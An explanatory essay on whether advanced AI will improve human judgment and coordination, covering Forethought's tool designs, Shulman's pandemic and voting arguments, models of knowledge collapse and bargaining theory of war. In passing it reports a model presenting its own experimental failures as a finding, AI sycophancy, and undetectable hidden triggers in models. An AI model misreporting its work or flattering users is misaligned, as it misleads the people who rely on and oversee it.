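# Will transformative AI make humans wiser or better at coordinating?

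## What the hope is and how it can be tested

People who plan for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that it will help humans form more accurate beliefs, make better choices and cooperate more, and that this help will arrive early enough to affect how humanity handles the most powerful systems. Research groups, career advisers and at least one leading AI company have put versions of this hope in writing. More capable AI will not necessarily fulfil it, because a system can solve problems that no person could solve and still leave people no wiser or more cooperative than before.

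### Transformative AI and where AI stands

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, took up the term "transformative AI" in 2016. In *What Open Philanthropy means by “transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser (2019) defines it as AI that sets off a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. He adds that most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) notes that it is far from obvious what it would mean for a particular advance to bring about change on that scale. One example it discusses is an AI system that makes major contributions to science. AI has arguably done this already, and no second industrial revolution has yet followed. The workable core of the definition is AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial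 revolution did. The definition does not require those changes to include better human judgment.

In December 2026 the strongest AI systems do some kinds of intellectual work better than any human has. In November, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #196*). METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long those tasks took human testers. On METR's original tasks that length doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and a November update that added much longer tasks found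 some abilities still growing exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

AI's judgment lags behind its other abilities. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America also reports. The research group Epoch AI gave six models eleven tasks from its own work, and in *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answer "not yet" to whether AI could do their jobs. This is probably because developers train models most effectively where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. It may take years to find out whether a research direction or a policy was a good choice. The hope therefore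 relies on the kind of work in which AI is currently weakest, though at the present pace that weakness may not last long.

### Plans that depend on the hope

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes the fullest case. In Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) the writers begin from the claim that humanity does not know what it is doing with AI, and propose tools "to help us to reason and coordinate through the transition". They sort the tools into five families:

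- tools for collective epistemics (epistemic means to do with forming accurate beliefs and knowing how sure to be of them), such as software that shows how reliable a speaker has been in the past;
- "angels-on-the-shoulder", personal aids that might, for instance, warn someone who is about to do a thing they will regret;
- tools for strategic awareness, such as forecasts on demand at the level of the best human forecasters;
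- coordination technology, including automated negotiation on behalf of each party;
- assurance and privacy technology, which would let one side verify that the other is keeping a deal without seeing all its secrets.

The writers concede that even with these tools, deep disagreements about values might persist, progress might still be too fast, and the problems might prove insurmountable. But they expect the tools to prevent avoidable failures.

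Some people think most of the risk could be avoided with better judgment. Lukas Finnveden's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (Forethought, 2024) attributes most of the risk of human extinction, and most of the risk of AI seizing power from humans, to "unforced errors", meaning outcomes that nearly all powerful people would reject if they saw them coming. He writes that he would more than halve his probability of an AI takeover if he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it. This is a personal estimate, not the result of a model.

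80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers with social impact, bases career advice on the same idea in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*. It wants society to "think more clearly, act more wisely, and coordinate more effectively". Part of its argument is that if AI packs a century of progress into a decade, decisions that used to take years may have to take months, so a tool that arrives after the dangerous systems may be useless. It suggests that a few hundred people should work on such tools for now, but warns that the field is immature and that some of the work could do harm.

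A more ambitious strategy, sometimes called societal uplift, makes a massive increase in collective reasoning and coordination a central defence against human extinction. This strategy would suffer the most if transformative AI does not make humans wiser or better at coordinating. Its proponents think it might deserve even higher priority than technical alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend.

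Among AI companies, Anthropic comes closest to stating the hope outright. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. It says that AI can help civilisation "be wiser, stronger, more compassionate, more abundant, and more secure", and that Anthropic wants Claude to help people be "smarter and saner" by their own lights. It adds that humans must first keep enough oversight of AI to catch and correct its flaws.

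OpenAI leaders Altman and Pachocki (2026) argue in *Built for broad benefit* that faster technical progress makes human judgment and public coordination "more important, not less", and they call for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary. They do not promise that AI will supply the judgment. OpenAI's *Our principles* also looks forward to growth in individual "potential, agency, and fulfillment", but does not include wisdom in that list.

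Almost none of these writers claim that AI will make people wiser by default. Forethought and 80,000 Hours say that it could, if someone builds the right tools in time and the right people use them. Anthropic expects a general-purpose model with a carefully shaped character to help. Evidence about ordinary chatbot use therefore mainly helps predict what will happen if nobody makes a special effort, while trials of purpose-built tools help estimate what such an effort could achieve. If ordinary use had bad results but the trials went well, the case for making the effort would be stronger.

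### Wiser, better coordinated, morally better

"Wiser" covers at least three abilities. The first is accurate belief, which means having more true beliefs and fewer false ones about things that matter to a decision. The second is calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70 per cent likely, about 70 per cent happen. A person can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on three days out of ten, a forecaster who announces a 30 per cent chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

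Choosing aims well is harder to define. It could reasonably mean choosing aims that people would still endorse after learning more and thinking longer, which is close to what both Forethought and Anthropic describe. There is no answer key to score this against, so researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as whether people later regret their choices.

Coordination means reaching and keeping arrangements that leave the parties better off than if they acted separately. Even well-informed parties can fail to coordinate. For example, a deal that would benefit all sides can fail because one side can't be trusted to keep it later, which political scientists call a commitment problem. 80,000 Hours separates epistemic tools from coordination tools for roughly this reason, and it lists tools for moral progress as a more speculative idea.

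An ordinary dispute shows how one of these things can improve without the others. Eight households share a well. With the help of an AI system, they work out that it will run dry in about ten years, and they are rightly unsure of the exact date. They all keep pumping anyway, because each suspects the others would cheat on any limit. One family knows exactly how much water its lawn uses but has never considered whether it wants a lawn. Coordination improves when the households install meters, agree on fines and stick to them. But to make up the shortfall, they divert a stream that feeds a farm further down, whose owner had no say in the decision, so their cooperation has made their conduct worse. One resident, troubled by this, stops watering her garden for the farmer's sake, but this doesn't help the farm because her water comes from the well, which isn't connected to the stream.

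Much of the writing in favour of AI tools says little about the farmer. 80,000 Hours does address his case in general terms. It grants that people with harmful goals will also benefit from better forecasts and bargaining, but answers that helping people understand the world and coordinate is usually good, assuming most people mean well. This argument relies on the good intentions people already have. Separate evidence is needed on whether AI could also improve those intentions.

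### Four tests

A claim that AI has made people wiser, more cooperative or better behaved can mean four different things, each of which needs different evidence.

Assisted performance is how well a person or group does while using a tool. Most experiments measure this because it can be done quickly. They usually compare people using the tool with people working unaided, but it also matters how well the tool does alone. If a doctor using a diagnostic program does better than a doctor without one but worse than the program alone, the doctor is making the program's diagnoses less accurate. The decisions are still better than those of an unaided doctor, but it would be odd to call the doctor wiser.

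Retained ability is how well the same person or group does once the tool is gone. Here the fair comparison is with people who spent the same time practising without the tool, because almost anyone improves a little with practice. Gains made with the tool may last, as they do with a good teacher, or they may disappear. They may even turn into losses if people got used to cognitive offloading, which means letting a tool do a mental task instead of doing it oneself.

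Courts, ministries, companies and armies make many of the decisions that matter to the plans above, but an institution can buy a tool, train its staff to use it and then decide exactly as it would have without it. Adoption figures and user satisfaction therefore don't show whether a tool improved an institution's decisions. The third test is whether institutions changed their decisions because of the tool, and whether the changes were improvements by a standard that people could have agreed on beforehand.

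The fourth test is whether the improvement lasts for years. Early gains could fade because novelty wears off, opponents learn to exploit a tool, and the firm that runs it may change what it rewards. An improvement in judgment, cooperation or moral conduct counts as lasting uplift if it persists for years and shows in real decisions, and the plans need something like it. AI chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so no study of them can yet have followed people for much more than four years.

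Success on one test implies little about the others. A finding of no effect deserves the same weight as a finding of benefit or harm, provided the study was large enough to detect an effect that matters. A trial with thirty participants is usually too small to do that.

### Does retained ability matter if the tool is always at hand?

One might object that the second test is unfair. We judge accountants on the work they do with spreadsheets, and if AI is as available as electricity, people should be judged on how well they perform with it. Askell and colleagues accept part of this objection. They write that people already rely on doctors and encyclopedias whose claims they cannot check, and that relying on AI can be just as healthy, as long as people's trust responds to whether the AI is reliable.

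That condition still requires some people to retain the ability, because someone has to notice when the tool is wrong, and a person who can no longer do the task at all is badly placed to notice. AI systems are also prone to sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy, and users are unlikely to report this kind of error. Not every user has to do the checking, just as few diners inspect a restaurant kitchen themselves. Finnveden proposes independent evaluators who would publish reports on how truthful AI systems are. But these evaluators would need the skill themselves, and somebody would have to train new ones. Finnveden also raises a slower danger, that people will lose much of their incentive to hold reasonable beliefs if AI makes all the decisions that matter to their power and success.

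How much retained ability matters seems to depend on the task. Losing the unaided skill does little harm in arithmetic or looking up case law. It does great harm in choosing aims, since Altman and Pachocki reserve "deciding what is worth doing" for people. Oversight of AI is the hardest case because, as Askell and colleagues warn, a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values without being aware of it, and an overseer who can judge the model only with the model's help has no independent check. A fall in unaided skill therefore doesn't refute the hope by itself, but a fall in people's ability to tell good AI advice from bad would come much closer to refuting it.

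### What a historical precedent can show

No study of chatbots can cover a decade yet, so evidence on lasting effects has to come mostly from older technologies. Four arguably resemble AI in the relevant way. The printing press and the internet made information much easier to get. Spaceflight gave a few people a view of the whole Earth that some say permanently changed their outlook. Professionals have also spent decades using decision-support tools, which are formulas, programs or procedures that offer advice but leave the decision to a person.

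Four cases are very few, and nobody drew them at random. Even if each technology had only an even chance of making people wiser, all four would succeed one time in sixteen. Three of the cases also lack a proper control group. Historians can't compare Europe with a similar continent that went without printing. They can compare towns that had an early press with towns that did not, but printers chose where to set up shop, presumably favoring places with customers who could read and pay. Astronauts volunteer, and space agencies then select among them. Researchers have run many controlled comparisons only for decision-support tools, so that precedent is probably the most informative, though it is the least dramatic.

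A precedent is also evidence only about the outcome that somebody measured. Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the electrification of rural America, and cite the longer lives and higher incomes of the twentieth century. That is a fair precedent for prosperity, but it has little bearing on whether electrification improved people's judgment.

History is better for ruling out claims, since one clear counterexample is enough to refute a generalization such as "cheaper information always makes people wiser". A well-documented case can also reveal a mechanism to look for in AI, or show how long a benefit took to appear. The delay matters because a benefit that took several generations would not reassure planners who expect a century of change in ten years.

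The largest difficulty is that AI differs in kind from the earlier tools. A press copies a person's argument, and the reader still has to follow it. A decision formula gives advice, usually on one narrow question, and leaves people to explain it. An AI system composes the argument, fits it to the person asking, answers objections and, if asked, draws the conclusion too. Earlier technologies were held back because most people had neither the time nor the training to use all the information they had gained, and AI might remove that obstacle. It might equally remove the practice that made readers better reasoners. Lessons from the past apply best to things AI leaves unchanged, such as the incentives of whoever publishes the information or the reluctance of officials to take advice, and worst where the benefit came from people doing the thinking themselves.

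## Arguments about whether AI will improve judgment

In a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of life with superhuman AI, made one of the fullest cases that AI will improve judgment. He argues that governing a country consists mostly of mental work by journalists, scientists, civil servants, politicians and voters, and that cheap AI should change mental work the most. He expects the most dramatic gains on questions that people now treat as matters of opinion, such as what a foreign leader intends or what a new law will do. When the most reasonable view is that a claim is "70 per cent likely" to be true, people who find the claim convenient act as if it were certain and their opponents act as if it were false, so an unbiased estimate would be very useful to both.

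### Shulman's pandemic example

Shulman works through how the COVID-19 pandemic would have gone if everyone involved had had an AI adviser that forecast better than any human and that they had good reason to trust.

The adviser would have been useful years before the outbreak. Influenza killed tens of millions of people in 1918, and two relatives of the COVID-19 virus had already caused smaller outbreaks. Shulman puts the economic damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and concludes that spending $100 billion a year on prevention would have been worthwhile. This is true if the spending lowers the yearly chance of a disaster that size by at least one percentage point.

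When the first patients reached hospitals in Wuhan, local officials had reason to play down the outbreak, because causing a panic could have hurt their careers. With good AI, national leaders would have pieced together what was happening from scattered reports, and would have had a forecast of how much an uncontrolled outbreak would hurt them. Local officials would also have had AI advice to report the cases. Following it would have protected them even if the alarm had turned out to be false, because they could have pointed out that they followed the best advice available.

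Shulman makes a similar argument about the United States. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention botched its test for the virus while stopping others from testing. A president who could see that the delay would hurt his chances of re-election would have overruled the agency. Shulman also thinks Operation Warp Speed, the programme that paid for mass production of vaccines before the trials had finished, should have spent at least ten times as much. He thinks it didn't partly because politicians fear blame for buying a vaccine that fails more than they value credit for one that arrives early. If every voter could look up what the trusted system had recommended, politicians would look much worse for failing after ignoring its advice than after following it.

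Shulman says it was common knowledge that a great pandemic was likely, and governments still did not prepare, so a better forecast alone would probably have changed little. Most of the benefit comes from changing the incentives of officials, so that they risk blame for ignoring good advice rather than for following it. That requires officials, their rivals and voters to accept the same adviser as credible before the crisis starts, which is harder to achieve than accuracy. Shulman calls this kind of trust a "potentially absolutely critical linchpin".

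### Why leaders and voters might listen

Shulman assumes that leaders want to stay in power and therefore want to know what will work, whether or not they value truth for its own sake. They could use AI systems that their own allies had built or audited, and act on the advice without first convincing the whole country. AI would also help them carry out decisions. A president who wanted faster vaccines could put an AI system in every office where the paperwork had stalled, which he could not do with trusted experts.

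He thinks the public matters too, but that a small part of it could be enough. Suppose 5 per cent of voters ask a trustworthy system which party will leave them better off in four years, and vote accordingly. If all of them switch from one party to the other, the gap between the parties moves by ten percentage points, more than the popular-vote margin in any American presidential election since 1988. Politicians would then have a reason to make people better off in ways the system could predict. The effect would be much smaller if the 5 per cent split between the parties, or if most of them lived where one party always wins. These voters would also need help assigning blame, for instance in separating the damage done by a hurricane from that done by a poor response.

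Shulman's main precedent is science, which won over the public and most elites because its results visibly worked, even where powerful factions did not want to hear them. He also points out that even poor news outlets seldom invent a source, because rivals can easily catch them. They mislead in subtler ways, for example by reporting so many true stories about crimes by one group that readers overestimate how common those crimes are. An AI system could estimate what an article leads readers to believe and compare those beliefs with the statistics, cheaply enough for a watchdog to check a billion claims. Shulman hopes this would make misleading selection as embarrassing as a made-up quotation.

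### Power, flattery and suspect advisers

Wiblin objected to Shulman that politics is about power as well as understanding. He suggested that Democrats had less reason than President Trump to want a quick vaccine before the 2020 election, and might have asked their own advisers how to slow it down. Shulman replied that most activists and voters would find deliberate sabotage horrible, and that it helps the saboteurs only when the public blames the wrong side, a mistake better advice would make rarer. This is a good answer where one side is secretly making everyone worse off. It is less convincing where interests openly conflict, because people who agree on how much harm a lockdown will do can still disagree about who should bear it.

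Shulman himself also raises the difficulty that people prefer news that flatters them. Hardly anyone would pay for a service that openly promised to lie, and even the Soviet party newspaper called itself *Pravda*, "truth", but people might well accept an AI companion that treated their religion or politics as beyond question and steered them away from anything that might weaken their faith. The companion would have to reason differently about doctrine than about everyday matters, such as whether a tap will turn on, and it could begin by discouraging users from noticing the inconsistency. Shulman replies that many readers also want a visibly rigorous source and will move towards honest AI as it becomes easier to recognise. Wiblin adds that most people he knows would find it creepy to seal themselves off from contrary evidence. Shulman calls the existing evidence on this mixed, and his reply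 is weakest for committed believers, who are the least willing to consult an honest adviser even though they have the most to learn from one.

A legislator who asks ChatGPT how to regulate OpenAI also has good reason to doubt an answer that favours OpenAI. Shulman proposes that rivals build their own models. Computer scientists on the left and the right could each train a system purely to predict events, then use interpretability techniques, which examine the concepts inside a neural network, to find out which claims it represents as true. If the results matched, even a casual voter could take that as a sign that they were right, much as agreement among geologists of every religion is a sign that plate tectonics is right. The match would be weaker evidence if all the systems had picked up the same mistakes from the same training text. Shulman also concedes that nobody can yet reliably rule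 out a hidden trigger that changes whose interests a model serves.

Wiblin asked whether people might simply remain as closed-minded with AI as they are now. Shulman thinks the combined effect will be "much better or much worse". Some falsehoods have always had few skilled defenders. For example, very few scientists will argue that the Earth is a few thousand years old. AI could produce unlimited competent propaganda for any doctrine. A dictatorship could require its officials to use systems that strengthen loyalty, and in time its leaders might sincerely believe what earlier leaders had only found useful. Shulman's best guess is still that AI will greatly improve public reasoning and that people will largely converge on the facts.

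### How reasoning might reinforce itself

Forethought's 2026 analysis of AI and collective reasoning gives a reason to expect such extremes. It sorts the possible effects into good, bad and ugly. The good effects come from tools that help people reason, and from wealth and automation that give people more time to think. The bad effects are accidents, as when AI makes the world more confusing or fills it with unreliable information. The ugly effects come from people who deliberately use AI to distort what others believe. Someone who does this out of a sincere belief that the public must be protected from a dangerous idea can do much the same damage as someone with malicious motives.

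Forethought mainly argues that good and bad reasoning both reinforce themselves. People who reason well can recognise which tools and sources would improve their reasoning further, while people who reason badly tend to pick worse ones and distrust anyone who might correct them. Forethought's example of good reasoning reinforcing itself is the Scientific Revolution. Its examples of bad reasoning doing so include cults that make members move in together and cut off doubting relatives. If this reinforcement is strong, the first AI tools that people adopt could matter far more than their immediate effects suggest, because everything later would build on them.

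But a self-reinforcing process can still level off. If each improvement in reasoning leads to another half as large, the total gain is only twice the first one (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2). Extreme results require each round to produce at least as much change as the one before, and nobody has measured whether it does. Forethought accepts that correcting forces will eventually stop the loops, but thinks it fairly likely that reasoning will first become much better or much worse than it has ever been.

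### Cheap feedback

Some sceptics think AI is already heading in the wrong direction because of how developers train it. A model attempts a problem many times, something scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Where a computer can do the scoring, as with a proof or a program, developers can run millions of attempts in the time it takes to learn whether one economic policy worked. So these sceptics expect AI to speed up mathematics and programming much more than philosophy, long-term strategy or policy.

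Users can rate an answer within seconds, long before they find out whether it was right. Training AI on these ratings could therefore make its advice more persuasive without making it more reliable.

Shulman partly anticipates this. He points out that there has been only one history to learn from. A system can practise on the separate lives of a million workers, but the world economy provides very few independent recessions, and training on one of them also reveals information about other events of the time. He proposes testing methods of reasoning on questions with known answers, then using the best methods on questions whose answers are unknown. Science has already found one such method in registered reports, where a journal agrees to publish a study before anyone knows the result. These studies seem to replicate far better than ordinary ones. Developers could look for a short list of similar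 rules for AI, then train a system to deceive people while obeying them. If the system couldn't deceive people under those rules, the rules would be worth trusting on harder questions. Developers would still be partly guessing about whether rules that work for forecasting elections also work for ethics, because no one could check the ethical answers.

Developers also have a partial substitute for automatic checking. Marchal, Chan and colleagues note in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that one AI model can now grade another against a rubric, a written list of what a good answer should contain, and that this has extended reward-based training to fields without automatic checks. But someone still has to decide what belongs in the rubric, and the grader has to apply it well. If the grader can't tell a deep answer from a merely fluent one, training will do little to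 teach the model the difference.

### What the 2026 evidence shows

If the sceptics are right, AI should be far ahead in mathematics and behind in open-ended research, and at the end of 2026 it is. In mathematics, Claude and Alpöge produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and has already helped to solve long-open problems. But fields where answers are easy to check don't all advance together. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model set a record on Epoch AI's mathematics index but trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in programming.

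Epoch tests AI models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, and grades the results by the standards it applies to employees. In the October 2026 round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, the two leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch could hand over a task only if a model met all of its requirements. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgment. While running a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit on answer length so low that 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test.

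Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models, including the two that lead its general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. This bias matters for training with rubrics, because a model that can't recognise work better than its own is a poor grader.

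AI research lies somewhere between mathematics and policy, since experiments give clear results but can be slow and expensive. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that AI cannot yet automate this research, based on early evidence from a test called InnovationEval.

This evidence supports the sceptics, but less decisively than the contrast suggests, because the two kinds of test use different standards. A mathematical success counts even if the model failed at a hundred other problems, while Epoch requires acceptable work on each task it sets. Epoch's tasks also differ considerably from governing a country. And the gap may be closing. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent in November, the same as its predecessor in October. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, though its predecessor had also scored 65. If the two rounds are comparable, one company's models improved a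 great deal at open-ended work within weeks, while another's did not improve at all. A lack of easily obtained feedback seems to slow progress in judgment without stopping it, though even a delay could defeat plans that need AI advice early.

### How good advice could erode knowledge

AI could give excellent advice and still leave people knowing less. In *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, Hila (2024) argues that reliable answers weaken people's incentive to understand the reasons behind them, and that people who don't understand those reasons are worse at their professional and civic duties. Others have modeled this concern mathematically.

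The simplest model has three quantities that change over time: human cognitive capacity, the quality of shared data and the capability of AI. People produce the data, AI learns from it, and people come to rely on AI. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, show that the three can grow together, stabilize or decline together, depending on how much people rely on AI. But they assume in their first equation that reliance reduces human capacity, so the decline follows largely from that assumption. Without reliance, capacity in their equations grows forever. They describe the work as conceptual and do not claim to have validated it.

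*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a more informative model, because the decline in it comes from individuals making sensible choices. Every decision in the model needs general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge that is useful in a single case, such as one patient's symptoms. People who study their own case learn some of both, but they gain personally only from the specific part. For example, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working system, but a clear public explanation of the bug would mostly help strangers.

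Three relationships drive the results:

- The main reward from a decision depends on the chance of getting the general part right multiplied by the chance of getting the specific part right. Perfect advice about one patient is therefore worth nothing if nobody understands the disease.
- A person's specific knowledge is the sum of what they knew already, what they learn by their own effort and what AI tells them. The more AI tells them, the less an extra hour of study improves their chances, so they study less.
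- General knowledge grows when people study and loses value as the world changes.

The third can be written as an equation, where K is the present stock of general knowledge, E is what this generation's study adds to it, and D is how much the world changes:

1 / (next K) = 1 / (K + E) + D

If K = 1, E = 1 and D = 0.5 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the right-hand side is 0.5 + 0.5, so the next K is also 1 and knowledge holds steady. If AI advice then halves the amount of study, so that E = 0.5, the next K is about 0.86, and K would eventually settle near 0.78 if study stayed at that level. But study falls further, because each hour of it yields less when there is less general knowledge to build on.

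This spiral can end in the total collapse of general knowledge if people cut back sharply enough on study when its reward falls. Acemoglu and colleagues measure this response by an elasticity, and the critical value is 4. When general knowledge is already scarce, cutting it to a quarter halves the reward for study and reduces the study needed to maintain the smaller stock to one sixteenth. With an elasticity of 4, halving the reward cuts study to one sixteenth, so people do just enough. With a higher elasticity, they do too little and the stock shrinks towards zero. In that case, AI above a certain level of accuracy causes collapse however much general knowledge society starts with. With an elasticity below 4, more accurate AI advice still lowers general knowledge but does not cause it to collapse.

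An elasticity above 4 is a strong assumption, since it means people give up more than nine tenths of their study when its reward halves. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, points out that nobody has measured the elasticity. But the elasticity determines only whether the collapse comes as a sudden trap. Even below 4, ever more accurate advice eventually drives general knowledge and human welfare towards zero. Both results assume that new general knowledge comes only from human effort.

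That assumption is now false in mathematics, where AI has produced new theorems that anyone can use. Acemoglu and colleagues recognize the problem and add a version of their model in which AI also makes discoveries, as it can where a machine can check the answers. Knowledge then never falls to zero, but better advice still lowers it. This version holds AI's rate of discovery fixed while its advice improves. In reality, the same systems have been getting better at both, so the result may not hold. Their pessimism is most plausible in fields such as policy, where checking is slow and AI has so far added the least knowledge.

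Other details could also change the outcome. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations, so older people can't pass on what they know to younger ones, and that everyone in it has the same preferences, so nobody studies out of love for the subject. As evidence, *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. But people may just have stopped posting easy questions that AI can answer, in which case society would have lost little knowledge.

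Acemoglu and colleagues derive a strange policy in which a regulator would deliberately make AI's personal advice less accurate. If general knowledge had fallen too low, the regulator would first suppress the advice completely, then allow it back up to a fixed level of accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* considers this politically infeasible. Both papers favour the less drastic remedy of getting better at pooling what people find out. In the model, this always raises welfare, because each person's study then helps more people and makes further study more worthwhile.

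## Arguments about whether AI will make agreement easier

AI could improve everyone's judgment and still do little for cooperation. Research on why wars happen offers a way to tell when better judgment would help. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would have done better to agree beforehand to whatever settlement ends it.

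Fearon gives two main reasons why states go to war instead of making a deal. First, they keep secrets about their strength and willingness to fight, and have reasons to lie about both. Second, even without secrets, one state may not trust the other to keep a deal. AI could probably help a lot with secrecy, but it can help less with this commitment problem and could make it worse.

### Two states and a prize

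Suppose two states, A and B, must divide a prize worth 1, such as a disputed province. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A would win with probability 0.6, and the war would do each side harm worth 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers peace if A takes less than 0.7. Any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both than fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. Its width equals the total harm to both sides, so a range exists whenever that total is above zero, provided that the states can divide the prize finely and are not risk-seeking.

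Now suppose they disagree about who would win. A believes its chance of winning is 0.7, so it demands at least 0.6. B believes A's chance is 0.4, so it will concede at most 0.5. No deal satisfies both, although the true range is as wide as before.

A forecast that both sides trusted would restore the range of settlements both would accept, even if the forecast was wrong. The range disappears only when the two sides' estimates differ by more than the total cost of war, which here is 0.2. If both accepted a mistaken forecast of 0.5, they could still settle on any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6. Avoiding a war therefore depends mostly on both sides trusting the forecast, whereas Shulman's pandemic adviser had to be accurate as well as trusted.

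Rational states that disagree about who would win a war could in principle compare what they know. Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to explain why they don't. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. Japan's chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it could not correct Russia's mistake. The Russians would have had no reason to believe boasts about Japanese troops, and revealing the plan of attack could have ruined it. An AI forecaster would have needed Japan's secrets to help, because one working from public information would probably have agreed with the European observers and made Russia more stubborn.

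States can also agree on the odds and still misjudge each other's willingness to fight. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6 and that war would cost A 0.1, but A does not know whether it would cost B 0.1 or 0.3. B would let A take 0.7 in the first case and 0.9 in the second. If A thinks the higher cost is 60 per cent likely, demanding 0.9 gives it an average of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is more than the 0.7 it could get safely. A therefore knowingly runs a 40 per cent risk of war. B gains nothing by saying its costs are low, because it would say so either way. In July 1914 German leaders discounted Russia's warnings over Serbia for this reason.

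### When better forecasts do not help

Suppose instead that the province yields income every year, and that both sides know A will be far stronger next year. A can promise to keep sharing as it does now, but next year it will be able to demand nearly everything, and B will be too weak to refuse. The most A can give B today is all of this year's income. Fighting now would give B a 40 per cent chance of keeping the province for good, which B may reasonably prefer. Both would be better off if A could bind itself to today's division, but no one can hold A to it.

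A forecast cannot fix this, because the two sides already agree about everything. As Fearon points out, B, the side losing power, doesn't need to fear an invasion to attack. It attacks to avoid the peace it would later have to accept. A better forecast could even do harm by removing any doubt B had that its position was about to collapse.

Wars of this kind may be common. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's sweeping claim that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that missing information is a poor explanation for long wars. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do, yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. Missing information also fits 1939 poorly, since Britain became more willing to fight as it became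 more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell traces several kinds of commitment problem to large, rapid shifts in power. If he is right, trusted forecasts would prevent some wars, but many others would still happen.

Perfect information doesn't prevent free-riding either. Suppose each of ten countries can spend 1 on preventing pandemics, and each contribution produces benefits worth 3, spread equally over all ten. If every country pays, each gets back 3 for the 1 it spent. But a country that stops paying saves 1 and loses only 0.3, so each is tempted to stop, and if all do, nobody gets anything. The countries already know all these numbers, so a cleverer adviser would only confirm that each is better off not paying, whatever the others do.

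*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two-player version of this problem, and gives the standard solution, a conditional commitment. If each country binds itself to pay only when the other nine do, a country that backs out loses the full 3. Several American states have made this kind of commitment, promising to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same. If the condition requires all ten countries to take part, any one of them can hold out for better terms, but if nine are enough, the tenth can benefit without paying.

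### Which tool removes which obstacle

Dafoe and colleagues divide the skills of cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and ask how AI research could improve each. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes products that might improve these skills. Forethought says designers should look for "defense-favoured" versions, which help protect society more than they help those who would harm it.

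**Fast negotiation** removes the labour of finding a deal, an obstacle that Fearon's model leaves out. Finding one is easy when two states are dividing one prize, but not when thirty parties, who form 435 pairs, have twenty issues to settle. In Forethought's design, an AI system interviews up to 300 people privately, works out where they agree, proposes a next step and revises it after complaints. Researchers have already tested simpler versions in experiments with AI mediators. For harder bargains, each party would have its own AI delegate, and the delegates would talk through a neutral mediator.

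Searching widely for deals also helps when a prize seems impossible to divide. Fearon notes that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts, and that states can usually add money or another issue to the bargain. An AI negotiator could try thousands of such packages. But Powell argues that these disputes are really commitment problems. The loser of a lottery, for example, can still fight. AI delegates could also still be sycophantic, and might bring back a deal that pleases their principal today over one that serves them well. Forethought acknowledges mathematical results showing that parties will sometimes benefit from misleading even an honest mediator.

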